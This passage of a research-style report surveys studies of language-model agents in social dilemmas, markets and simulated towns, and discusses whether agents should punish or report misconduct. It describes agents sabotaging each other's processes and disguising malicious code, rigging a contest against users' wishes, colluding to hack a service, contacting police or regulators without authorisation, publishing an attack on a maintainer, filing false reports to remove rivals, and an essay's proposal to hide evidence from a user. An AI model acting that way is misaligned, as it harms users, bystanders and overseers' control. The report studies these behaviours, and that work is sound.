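The last two rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models often free-rode. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time and mostly avoided the group with sanctions. It wrote in one explanation that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

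The models that cooperated seldom fined anybody, and GPT-4o never did, which makes it doubtful that fines kept them cooperating. Agents that were going to contribute anyway may have preferred a group in which they could reward one another. The threat of fines could still have had an effect, but the study did not test whether these models would have contributed less without it.

Fines also waste tokens. A reward moves one token from one agent to another, while a fine destroys four, one of the punisher's and three of the target's. The o3-mini agents at the high reasoning setting contributed a respectable 12.6 tokens on average but ended with 37, less than the 40 each would have had if no agent had contributed or fined anyone. Fines probably explain most of the loss, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of this model.

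Whether agents gain from the power to punish seems to depend on how sparingly they use it. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), populations of 12 agents played a game in which a donor gives up some units and the recipient gets twice as many. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those on GPT-4o.

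Vallinder and Hughes then let agents give up some of their own resources to punish others. The Claude population scored higher still, but the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash populations did not benefit. Anagnou and Salge explain that the Claude agents rarely punished, while the Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. These models are now old, so the differences between them matter less than the fact that the same rule helped one population and not another.

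### Learning to punish by trial and error

Dasgupta and Musolesi studied agents that had no language and no inherited human habits. Five agents learned to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma over 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. In some simulations, agents could punish their own partner after each round (direct punishment). In others, randomly chosen bystanders could punish either player (third-party punishment), and some simulations allowed both.

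An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. Few agents would learn to punish at that loss, so the simulation gave a bonus to any agent that punished a defector. The bonus was 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 points in the other, for a net gain of 2. Each agent also had a public reputation score, which rose by 1 for cooperating and 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and 3 for punishing a cooperator.

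Direct punishment increased cooperation, and it worked better when agents could also use reputations to choose partners. Third-party punishment eventually led to more cooperation, and populations that used both kinds reached that level fastest. But the populations that used only direct punishment earned the most points overall. The rate of cooperation alone can therefore be a misleading measure of a system, because agents can lose more points enforcing cooperation than they gain from the extra cooperation.

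The scoring has a loophole because two agents that both defect and then punish each other gain −1 + 2 = 1 point of reputation each, the same as two cooperators. A public record that credits agents for punishing wrongdoers should therefore also consider what the punishers did themselves. Cooperation still grew, but the simulation helped by rewarding agents for punishing and determining without error who deserved it. In a market, somebody has to pay for such bonuses, and the fund's agent would have to work out for itself whether a cancelled order was spoofing.

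### Retaliation over a misunderstanding

Agents can correctly recognize that somebody is obstructing them but misunderstand why. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Whenever one installed its version, it undid another's work.

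With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed the others' processes. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's. Yet each agent was following an instruction that happened to conflict with the other two agents' instructions, and none had set out to harm another.

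These were blind judgements in the sense used earlier. Each agent knew what the others had done to its work and assumed they had the most hostile motives. The conflicts that ended well did so because the agents found out what the others had been told to do. Those agents left apologies in files, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. One agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote: "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

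How often this happened depended on the model. Across 120 episodes per model, 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents running on the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so capability alone did not prevent the fighting.

Some truces also went against the owners' interests. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a performance contest between the programming languages. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers conceded gracefully and abandoned what their users had asked for.

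Similar feuds could start in a market even without conflicting instructions. Suppose two honest agents judge one of each other's acts every round, and each wrongly condemns 5 per cent of innocent acts. Over 20 rounds they make 40 judgements, and the chance of at least one false condemnation is 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 87 per cent. One such mistake is enough to start a feud if the accuser imposes a fine and the other agent takes it as an attack. An agent that believes another has harmed it should therefore ask for an explanation before taking serious action, unless the harm is still going on.

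### Contracts and mediators

Agents can sometimes avoid judging and punishing each other by changing the game before they play it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *CoopEval*, which they call morality-agnostic because the methods are meant to work even among purely selfish agents.

One is a contract that moves points between the players. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator gives that cooperator 2 points.

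| A player's own points | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| No contract, cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| No contract, defect | 3 | 1 |
| Contract, cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Contract, defect | 1 | 1 |

Without the contract, a player does better by defecting, whether the other player cooperates or defects. The contract makes cooperating the better choice in either case by requiring a defector to pay the victim. This payment doesn't reduce the players' combined payoff, and neither player has to judge the other's character.

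A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player if only that player delegates. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it earns 2 points instead of 1 when the other player delegates too.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four social dilemmas and had the agents propose and vote on the contracts and mediators. They rescaled the results so that 0 means everybody defected and 1 means everybody cooperated. Without any mechanism, the average was 0.07. When partners changed, records of past conduct raised it to between 0.23 and 0.32, depending on how much the records contained. Repeated play with the same partner raised it to 0.59, mediators to 0.70, and contracts to 0.80. The newer models nearly always defected when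 there was no mechanism, with or without reasoning, so the cooperative habits that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in older models cannot be relied on.

*CoopEval* did not include fines by other players. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared such fines with contracts and mediation in a simulated market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. After round 50, Ng and Shen began adding saboteurs that always cheated, and by round 151 there were 16. The table gives the average honest agent's total gain.

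| Mechanism | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes a trade if both agents delegate it | 359 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents drop some trading links and request others | 339 | 1,352 |
| Central regulator | Warnings, then rising fines, then suspension | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can only send messages | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Signed terms with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
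| Reputation | A public score based on past trades | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | Agents pay a fee to file complaints | 206 | 852 |
| Peer fines | One unit spent takes three from the target | 189 | 685 |

Fines imposed by other agents did worst, far worse than having no mechanism. Second-order free-riding, which Ng and Shen blame, cannot fully explain this. If every agent had left the fining to others, the market should have done about as well as the one without a mechanism. But the market with peer fines earned about 40 per cent less in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteurs arrived. The agents may have wasted resources on fines, or the prospect of fines may have discouraged trade. The result may also have been bad luck, because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. The large gap between mediation and peer fines is probably real, but the regulator's small lead over no mechanism could easily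 be chance.

Contracts did much worse here than in *CoopEval*, where the players voted on a single contract and then played under it. These agents had to propose, review and sign a contract before they could rely on it. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market without a mechanism, and breached about a fifth of the signed contracts that came due. Contracts seem to suit a few important dealings better than thousands of small ones.

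Mediation was easier to use, because delegating a trade took one action and cost nothing. It also worked fairly well against more sophisticated saboteurs, which ran on the same language model and tried to turn honest traders against each other. The most effective of six attacks reduced the average honest agent's gain to 1,350.

Contracts and mediators cover only what somebody thought to write down. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what selfish agents achieve and what would be best for the group. Agents that give weight to the group's welfare can close it. So even a well-designed market depends partly on the agents' own ethics.

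### A simulated town with enforced rules

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared punishment with prevention. Ten agents running on a Grok model lived in a simulated town where they could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, rob or commit arson. In some runs, nothing enforced the rules. In others, agents could report crimes, and a proven report brought an automatic penalty. In a third set, the system blocked every criminal action.

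Over five runs of each kind, the agents committed 191 crimes without enforcement. With penalties, they committed 267 when proof depended on witnesses and 260 when it came from a signed record of every action. With prevention, the system refused 37 attempts and no crimes occurred. The design guaranteed that result, so it is not evidence of the agents' dispositions, but the penalties' failure to reduce crime is informative.

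The failure was partly because victims had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran the two punishment conditions again and let agents report from anywhere, and agents reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92 per cent of reports, compared with 42 per cent when proof depended on witnesses. There were also fewer crimes with the record (118) than with witnesses (154).

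The agents nevertheless kept attacking those who had reported them. One agent, Anchor, committed 86 per cent of the crimes in the second experiment and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of that conflict.

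Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not deter the agent that received them, but their figures suggest that it could still expect to gain more from crime than it lost in penalties. Intimidating somebody gained 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. If agents report a third of crimes and nearly all the reports are proven, the expected penalty is about 0.33 × 210 = 69 points, so an offender that only weighed gains against losses would also have continued. Penalties would have had to follow at least 38 per cent of crimes to remove the expected gain from intimidation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Anchor would have responded to a penalty that outweighed the gain. In *Law in Silico*, a 2025 study that Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite, simulated crime rates did fall when agents believed that punishments were more severe, although those agents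 made only single decisions.

The other nine agents committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 without it. This may be deterrence, but their prompts also told them that proof was certain, so the difference could come from either the proof itself or being told about it.

When one party is responsible for preventing crimes, prevention depends on that party's honesty. In a further experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the system that blocked crimes. There were no crimes when that organisation was honest, but when it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agent and upheld none of the 42 complaints. The same cheating had no effect when each organisation checked every action for itself. A mediator in a market has the same weakness, because traders who delegate to it must trust its operator.

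Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system that performed best, which is a reason for caution, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published all the runs. They also used only one model and one persistent offender, whose instructions rewarded conflict. A population of ordinary profit-seeking agents might respond better to penalties.

### What prevention cannot stop

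Prevention works better than punishment when a rule can identify a wrong as an agent attempts it. An exchange can hold a seller's shares and a buyer's money until both have arrived, so neither trader can take one without handing over the other, and neither has to judge whether its partner will pay. Spoofing is much harder to prevent because the exchange permits each order and each cancellation, and a ban on cancelling would also stop honest market makers. Agents in the simulated town could likewise mislead or insult each other through messages the system allowed. Somebody has to judge such conduct afterwards, and the threat of a sanction may be the best deterrent.

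To deter an offence, a sanction has to exceed the offender's gain by enough to make up for the offences that go unpunished. If a seller gains £8,000 each time it spoofs and the exchange penalises three cases in ten, the fine has to exceed £26,667. The exchange could raise the fine further instead of catching more spoofers, but each mistaken conviction would then do more damage.

An exchange that charges all its members for surveillance solves the second-order dilemma of who pays for enforcement, because no trader can leave the cost to the others. The penalty for an agent's misconduct should usually fall on its owner. Fining an agent like Anchor is of little use while it is still instructed to seek conflict, but an owner who loses money can change the instructions.

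Letting agents fine each other makes most sense in a small system with a reliable log, where everyone can see who defected and the designer can limit what each agent may spend. Little evidence supports allowing it among strangers in an open market.

Punishment by peers also requires some peers to object. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had coordinated in secret. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that these agents met in a shared store of software packages, and that most of those active there joined the attack. When a whole group takes part, any sanction has to come from an outsider who has found out what the agents did.

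## Reporting misconduct to people and authorities

Outsiders can't stop a group's misconduct until they find out about it, and another agent may be the first to notice. That agent can report the misconduct to a person instead of punishing anyone itself. The person may have evidence and powers that the agent lacks, and can check the accusation before acting on it. How much good or harm the report does depends largely on who receives it.

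### Whom to tell

After a fund's agent turns down a seller's proposal to spoof together, it can report the proposal to the fund, the exchange, or an outside party such as the financial regulator, the police or a newspaper.

The fund is the agent's principal, the person or company it acts for. Reporting misconduct to a principal is rarely controversial, because the principal can read the transcript and drop the matter if the agent misunderstood. But a fund consists of several people, and if the trader who runs the agent has been arranging such deals, a report to the trader would warn the culprit. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay in favour of letting AI systems report misconduct inside AI companies, gives the example of a safety engineer whose own monitoring system catches them copying company data. An agent therefore needs a second contact, such as a compliance officer.

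The exchange can see the whole order book, knows who owns each account and may have had other complaints about the same seller. But a report could reveal the fund's own orders, so the fund should decide beforehand what its agent may send.

Writing to an outside body without permission is much riskier. The agent may breach a duty of confidentiality in its owner's name, and it cannot take the message back. The accused may also have to answer to an authority before anyone who knows the market has looked at the evidence.

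A simple calculation shows how much more certain the agent should be in this last case. Let *p* be the chance that the accusation is right, *G* the gain from a true report and *L* the loss from a false one. Reporting does more good than harm on average if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With some invented figures:

| Recipient | Loss if the report is false | Gain if it is true | Chance needed |
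|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's compliance officer | £10 | £990 | 1% |
| Exchange | £500 | £2,000 | 20% |
| Outside body | £20,000 | £5,000 | 80% |

The gain in the last row is modest because the exchange could usually have dealt with the matter itself. When misconduct is rare, even a good judge's flags may be right only about one time in six. That accuracy is more than enough to justify a report to the compliance officer, but slightly too low for the exchange and far too low for a regulator. If the officer checks the flag and finds more evidence, the accusation may become strong enough to pass on.

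The losses in the table should include those of the accused. A fund that counts only its own losses will report too readily, because most of the harm from a false report falls on someone else.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic uses a statement of values called *Claude's Constitution* in training its Claude models. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask the models not to help other AI systems, including other copies of Claude, with unsafe behaviour, and to report such behaviour to appropriate people if asked.

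"Unsafe" here refers to conduct such as deceiving one's principals, escaping monitoring, resisting correction or taking drastic action that nobody approved. A seller's agent that spoofs on its owner's orders may do none of these things. The constitution's general rules on honesty fit that case better. Under them, a Claude model should volunteer information that it reasonably thinks its user would want, so a fund's agent should mention the seller's proposal.

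On reporting to outsiders, Askell and Carlsmith discuss a case in which Claude finds evidence during a task that the company deploying it is organising a huge fraud that will harm thousands of people. They acknowledge that the argument for intervening seems compelling. But Claude would have to be right that the evidence is conclusive, that intervening is the best response, that the benefits outweigh the risk of a mistake, and that the situation is outside its normal work. If it had a 90 per cent chance of being right about each, and the chances were independent, it would be right about all four only 66 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>).

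Askell and Carlsmith give several reasons why a model should be more cautious than an employee with the same evidence. It often doesn't know about innocent explanations or investigations already under way. It may be unable to verify a claim, take time to reflect or consult a colleague, and somebody may have planted the evidence to provoke it. Many copies of a model work at once, so they can repeat the same mistake in many conversations. Askell and Carlsmith therefore prefer raising concerns or declining to continue, ideally before the task begins. They reserve independent action for cases with overwhelming evidence and extremely high stakes.

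Anthropic has also published stricter wording that in effect asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, and to tell its principals about rogue behaviour by other AI systems even if they haven't asked. Similarly, a 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, told models not to make enforcing law or morality a goal of their own, and gave whistleblowing as an example. According to *AIs as Whistleblowers*, the Model Spec also asks models to disclose side effects, such as deleting a user's files, but only those of their own actions.

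If a model reports other agents' misconduct only when asked, an owner who wants to hear about it should put a standing request in the model's instructions, along with the name of the person to tell.

### What models do in tests

Models do not always follow the rules their developers publish. O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models* reports that Anthropic's models tried to contact the police or take other action when testers asked them to do something that might be illegal. Other researchers reproduced this behaviour in Claude and in other companies' models, but the article's author knew of no case outside research.

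*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) studied the behaviour more systematically by placing agents with access to tools in staged cases of misconduct and measuring how often they disclosed it to outsiders, such as regulators, without the user's instruction or knowledge. Disclosure rates varied widely between model families and rose substantially when the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, encouraged the agent to act morally. Rates fell when the task was more complex, and also when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it more obvious alternatives to whistleblowing.

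A fund that has never thought about whistleblowing might tell its agent to act ethically only to stop it from spoofing, and the moral prompt would also make the agent more likely to write to the regulator. The effect of the other outlets is encouraging if agents are raising their concerns internally when they can, but the rate of external reports would fall just as much if agents were ignoring the misconduct because they were busy.

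Some of this behaviour has persisted in later models. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, in which every observed case of whistleblowing arose inside an organisation that was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic calls the behaviour unintended and advises against giving these models powerful tools where they may read apparent evidence of grave institutional wrongdoing. Following that advice would rule out giving them such tools for much of a compliance department's work.

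An agent can also help a person report misconduct instead of reporting it itself. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes coaching whistleblowers among its case studies of alignment failures, alongside sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These cases are presumably grouped together because the model worked against the people who had deployed it, and a developer may object to that even when the cause is good.

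These whistleblowing tests all concern wrongdoing by people or companies, so they are a poor guide to whether an agent would report another agent. They could underestimate reporting, because an agent that exposes its own company acts against its principal, while one that reports a stranger's agent usually helps its principal. They could also overestimate it, because models may have learned from human writing to treat corporate fraud as a reason to call the authorities, and they have read far less about misbehaving software agents.

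The closest evidence on agents as culprits comes from Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, where agents reported more often once they no longer had to walk to a police station. This suggests that ease of reporting matters, at least for victims. But the town had a police station and known penalties, so the result is weak evidence about whether a trading agent would report something suspicious it noticed during another task. A more direct test would give agents the same evidence twice, naming a person as the culprit in one version and an AI agent in the other.

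### Human observers of delegated misconduct

*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat similar comparison with people as the observers. It used a game in which an agent reports the results of die rolls and false reports can earn money at a charity's expense. Participants acting as principals told either a human agent or a language model how strongly to favour profit over accuracy. With 600 principals and three language models, delegating to AI harmed the charity more than delegating to people did. In earlier experiments, people were more willing to request profitable misconduct from AI agents than from human ones, and AI agents were more likely to comply, which may explain the difference.

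In a further study, 300 observers could pay to flag a principal's instruction. Flagging cancelled the principal's gain and gave the money to the charity. Observers were more likely to flag more unethical instructions, and it made no difference whether a person or an AI had received them. Principals made more unethical requests of AI agents, so observers flagged those principals more often. When Purcell and colleagues combined these flags with the agents' behaviour, the extra harm from delegating to AI disappeared.

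This is good evidence that people will pay to stop misconduct that somebody has delegated to a machine. It is also a reason for reports to target whoever gave the instruction, since the observers judged the instruction. Unlike a bystander in a market, though, the observers could read it. The fund's agent sees only the seller's orders and messages, so the exchange would have to get the instructions from the seller's owner before it could treat a report the same way.

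The flag in this game also worked more like a fine than a report, because it took effect without any investigation. That is reasonable when the observer can see the decisive evidence on the screen. If observers had to infer the instruction from a few die rolls, they would sometimes flag honest principals who had been lucky.

### The case for AI whistleblowers

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI companies should give the systems they use internally a channel for reporting misconduct, and train them to use it. The argument assumes that whistleblowing is desirable in general, and then runs as follows:

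1. AI systems inside a company will come across evidence of misconduct, because they read its code, messages and logs.
2. Developers could probably train them to investigate such evidence and report it when appropriate. So far, developers have treated this behaviour as a fault and haven't tried to make models good at it.
3. The closest alternatives have weaknesses. Employees may understand less of the daily work as AI takes it over, and they risk their careers by reporting. An AI system that tells only its user may be telling the culprit.
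4. Companies should therefore set up the channel.

The essay describes a hypothetical agent that has to speed up a training process. The agent happens to open a file of access permissions and finds that an outside account can reach unreleased models. The agent's own user had given the account this permission and switched off the alerts for unauthorised access. If the agent could talk only to that user, it would have no safe way to raise the matter.

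According to the essay, whistleblowing is most useful against people, because a company can inspect and correct its own AI system directly if it misbehaves, at least until such systems learn to resist correction. This reasoning doesn't apply when the system belongs to another company. A fund cannot inspect or correct a seller's agent, and the seller may not know what its agent is doing. Reporting is then one of the few ways to alert somebody who can fix the problem.

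However, the first step of the argument is weaker between companies. The agent in the training example could read the permissions file and trace who had changed it. A fund's agent sees little of a seller's conduct beyond their dealings with each other, so its reports will usually be leads for someone else to follow up.

### The case against

The most immediate objection is that false or trivial reports could bury the true ones. The essay concedes that AI systems may lack context and misjudge how strong their evidence is. It suggests acting on their reports as little as possible until their reliability is known. In its example of appropriate care, an agent notices that somebody has removed three cases from a safety test with the comment that they were unreliable. The agent checks before reporting this and files no report because it finds that two senior engineers approved the change, a ticket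 recorded the problem, and better tests replaced the old ones.

A fund's agent could rarely investigate a seller's cancelled orders as thoroughly, because the seller doesn't disclose its reasons for cancelling. The agent could ask, but this would alert a guilty seller that someone was watching.

This need for secrecy is a more serious difficulty, at least inside a company. In another of the essay's examples, an agent discovers that its user has asked it to leave a known failure out of an incident report, soften a description of dangerous model behaviour, and prepare misleading talking points for an audit. The essay recommends that the agent finish its current task, if it is legitimate, without showing suspicion, while recording the evidence in a workspace that reviewers and monitoring systems can see but the user cannot. It acknowledges that such a workspace could also help a misaligned system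 to scheme.

An agent with this training has learned to hide things from the person it works for when it judges that person untrustworthy, and it is hard to be sure that it will do so only on good grounds. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to withhold information but not to deceive its principals, and an agent that behaves normally to avoid alarming its user comes close to deception. Such secrecy seems easier to defend if a person other than the user promptly learns of each case.

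Whistleblowing may also add little. An AI company that already monitors nearly everything its staff and systems do may catch the same misconduct without it, although the monitoring team could be compromised. Reports invade employees' privacy and may breed mistrust. Companies have little commercial reason to install a system that can report them, so the essay suggests regulation may be necessary.

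The essay leaves open whether an agent should carry out a harmful instruction and report it afterwards, instead of refusing. To collect evidence, a trading agent might join the seller's scheme. It would then have to place false orders that harm other traders, and its owner would be answerable for them. Refusing and keeping the transcript is much safer.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to a police website without intending to expose anybody. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them.

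The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

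The incident is weak evidence about how well models judge misconduct, since the model had no evidence about the murder and was only completing an exercise. It is better evidence that an agent able to fill in web forms can contact the police, whether or not anyone has decided that it should. A rule in the agent's training may not prevent this, so an owner who wants no outside reports should block its access to sites that accept them as well as telling it not to send any.

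The spam label prevented harm in this case, but a true tip from an agent might have received the same label. Police and regulators who expect false messages from machines have good reason to ignore them all, so each careless report makes them less likely to act on an accurate one.

When an agent publishes an accusation, nobody else has a chance to check it first. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used Python software library describes how an AI agent wrote and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. He took this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He did not know who owned the agent. The person who had set it up later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. An accused person can hardly demand a correction when the agent's owner is unknown, and this alone is a good reason not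 to publish agents' accusations until a named person has approved them.

### Hotlines for agents

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) describes two new hotlines that let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. These could help an agent that meets a suspicious stranger on the open internet, where it may have no exchange to complain to and its owner may not know whom to contact. Without a suitable channel, the agent has to stay silent or improvise, and improvising can go wrong even when the agent means no harm. For example, Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.7 mentions a few cases in which the model risked exposing confidential data, mostly by sending it through an external service when a tool was blocked.

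An independent hotline is still an outside body to the agent's owner, so the owner should decide in advance whether the agent may use it, for which kinds of conduct, and what data it may include in a report. An agent that follows the developers' rules described above would need this permission anyway. Requiring the agent to tell its owner first has little downside unless the harm is urgent or the owner is involved in the misconduct.

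A useful report would contain the messages or actions that the reporting agent saw, whatever identifies the other agent and its owner, and the innocent explanations the reporter considered. It should also include the reporter's own instructions. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents on one server, each could truthfully have reported the others for destroying its work. Only their instructions would have shown that their tasks conflicted.

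A hotline that receives a report of misconduct has to contact the accused agent's owner, who can often settle the matter quickly by producing the agent's instructions and logs. If the hotline cannot find the owner, it can warn other agents, but it would be spreading an accusation that nobody has had a chance to answer.

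## False accusations and how reporting systems can withstand them

An agent may also make an accusation it knows is false. A seller's agent, for example, gains if the exchange suspends a rival, and sending a report takes very little effort. A reporting system therefore has to handle deliberate lies as well as honest mistakes.

### Agents that report their rivals

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested how language-model agents use a reporting system in three simulated environments, each lasting up to 15 rounds. In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents posted advertisements, 64 simulated users voted for the posts they preferred, and votes were the agents' reward. In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answered the same request and five simulated users picked the winner. In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake of 3,000 fish, and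 each could take up to 100 per round.

The norms in the agents' prompts came from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage rules and a United Nations code on responsible fishing. In the first experiments, a single report removed an agent for the rest of the run.

Ye and Steinhardt designed half of the agents in each run to misbehave. In some runs, they fine-tuned these agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to advertising, fishing or reporting. The other half received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they used a prompt to make the bad agents misbehave instead. In one prompt they told the agents to win at all costs, in another they added a hint that the enforcement system could eliminate competitors, and in a third they explicitly told the agents to file reports to eliminate competitors.

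The agents trained on the bad data broke norms far more often than the others. In the marketing and chatbot environments, a much larger share of their reports was also false, although nothing in their training concerned reports. Compliant agents disappeared nearly as fast as norm-breakers, which made the mechanism useless. One agent explained that its target sold a competing product and that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Ye and Steinhardt saw false reports again with a different base model, and the reports became more common with more bad training data.

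In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports, and the system removed norm-breakers faster than compliant agents.

### Incentives to lie

Ye and Steinhardt explain the difference by what an accuser gains. In marketing, a rival takes votes whether or not its advertisements are honest, so an accuser gains from removing any rival. In fishing, the rivals that break the norms do the most damage.

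The lake's arithmetic shows how much damage they do. After each round's catch, the remaining stock *P* grows by

0.3 × *P* × (1 − *P*/3,000).

If 20 agents each take 100 fish in the first round, they leave 1,000, which grow to 1,200. If they try to repeat this, they empty the lake and nobody earns anything more. The stock grows fastest at 1,500 fish, gaining 225 a round, so 20 agents could each take about 11 indefinitely. Even a selfish agent has good reason to report a rival that takes 100, and much less reason to report one that takes 11.

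This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Fishers lose nothing by reporting, so a purely calculating fisher would report moderate rivals too, since their removal also leaves more fish. False reports in marketing also did not become rarer as the number of agents grew from 16 to 64. If the votes are spread evenly, removing one of 16 agents gives each of the others about 0.27 extra votes per round, while removing one of 64 gives them only 0.016. The agents seem to have recognized rivals as obstacles without calculating how much they would gain from removing them.

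In marketing and chatbots, prompted agents told only to win filed somewhat more false reports than well-behaved agents, and came close to the fine-tuned agents' level only when they had the hint. In fishing, however, they accused one another so freely that most of the population was gone within three rounds. An operator who has tested agents in one market therefore cannot assume they will report honestly in another.

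### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- **Immediate removal:** the system acts on every report, as in the first experiments.
- **Checking:** a very small language model reads the norms, the accuser's reason and the accused agent's recent actions. The system removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. This stops many false reports, but every report costs a check, and a liar can try again in the next round.
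- **Removal of failed accusers:** if the check does not confirm a report, the system removes the accuser. This deters liars, but one honest mistake costs as much as a campaign of lies.
- **Reputation-weighted reports:** each agent has a reliability score, which starts at 2/3. When it reports another agent, the system adds this score to a running total of suspicion against the accused. Once the total reaches 2/3, the system runs a check, updates the accusers' scores and resets the total.
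- **Escalating penalties:** the mechanism is the same, except that each false report counts more heavily against the accuser than the last.

Under the last two mechanisms, an agent that files a false report loses influence. The system removes that agent only if other agents report it and a check confirms a violation.

The reliability score after *v* confirmed and *f* false reports is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty).

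The constants are equivalent to starting every newcomer with two confirmed reports and one false one. With equal weights, the penalty for *f* false reports is *f*. An asymmetric rule makes it 3*f*, so a false report counts three times as much as a confirmed one. The escalating rule adds 3 for the first false report, 6 for the second, 9 for the third and so on, for a total of 3*f*(*f* + 1)/2.

For an accuser with ten confirmed reports and ten false ones, the rules give very different scores:

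| Rule | Penalty | Reliability | Confirmed reports needed to return to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10 | 12/23 ≈ 0.52 | 20 |
| Asymmetric | 30 | 12/43 ≈ 0.28 | 60 |
| Escalating | 165 | 12/178 ≈ 0.07 | 330 |

Two reports from agents with a score of 0.52 would trigger a check. At a score of 0.07, it would take ten.

The steep penalty is a defence against accusers that file true reports to offset the damage false ones do to their score. With equal weights, an agent can keep its score above 2/3 indefinitely as long as fewer than a third of its reports are false. The asymmetric rule lowers that limit to one in seven, and under the escalating rule any fixed share of false reports eventually brings the score below 2/3. An agent that files 300 reports, with the true ones first, could include 100 false ones without falling below 2/3 under equal weights, 42 under the asymmetric rule and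 nine under the escalating rule.

### Results in twelve settings

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by comparing the shares of norm-breakers and compliant agents it had removed as removals accumulated over the run. A score of 1 is equivalent to random removal, and higher is better. The best score in each row is in bold. The reputation column uses equal weights because they did not run the plain asymmetric rule.

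| Environment | Bad agents | Immediate removal | Checking | Failed accusers removed | Reputation | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
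| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
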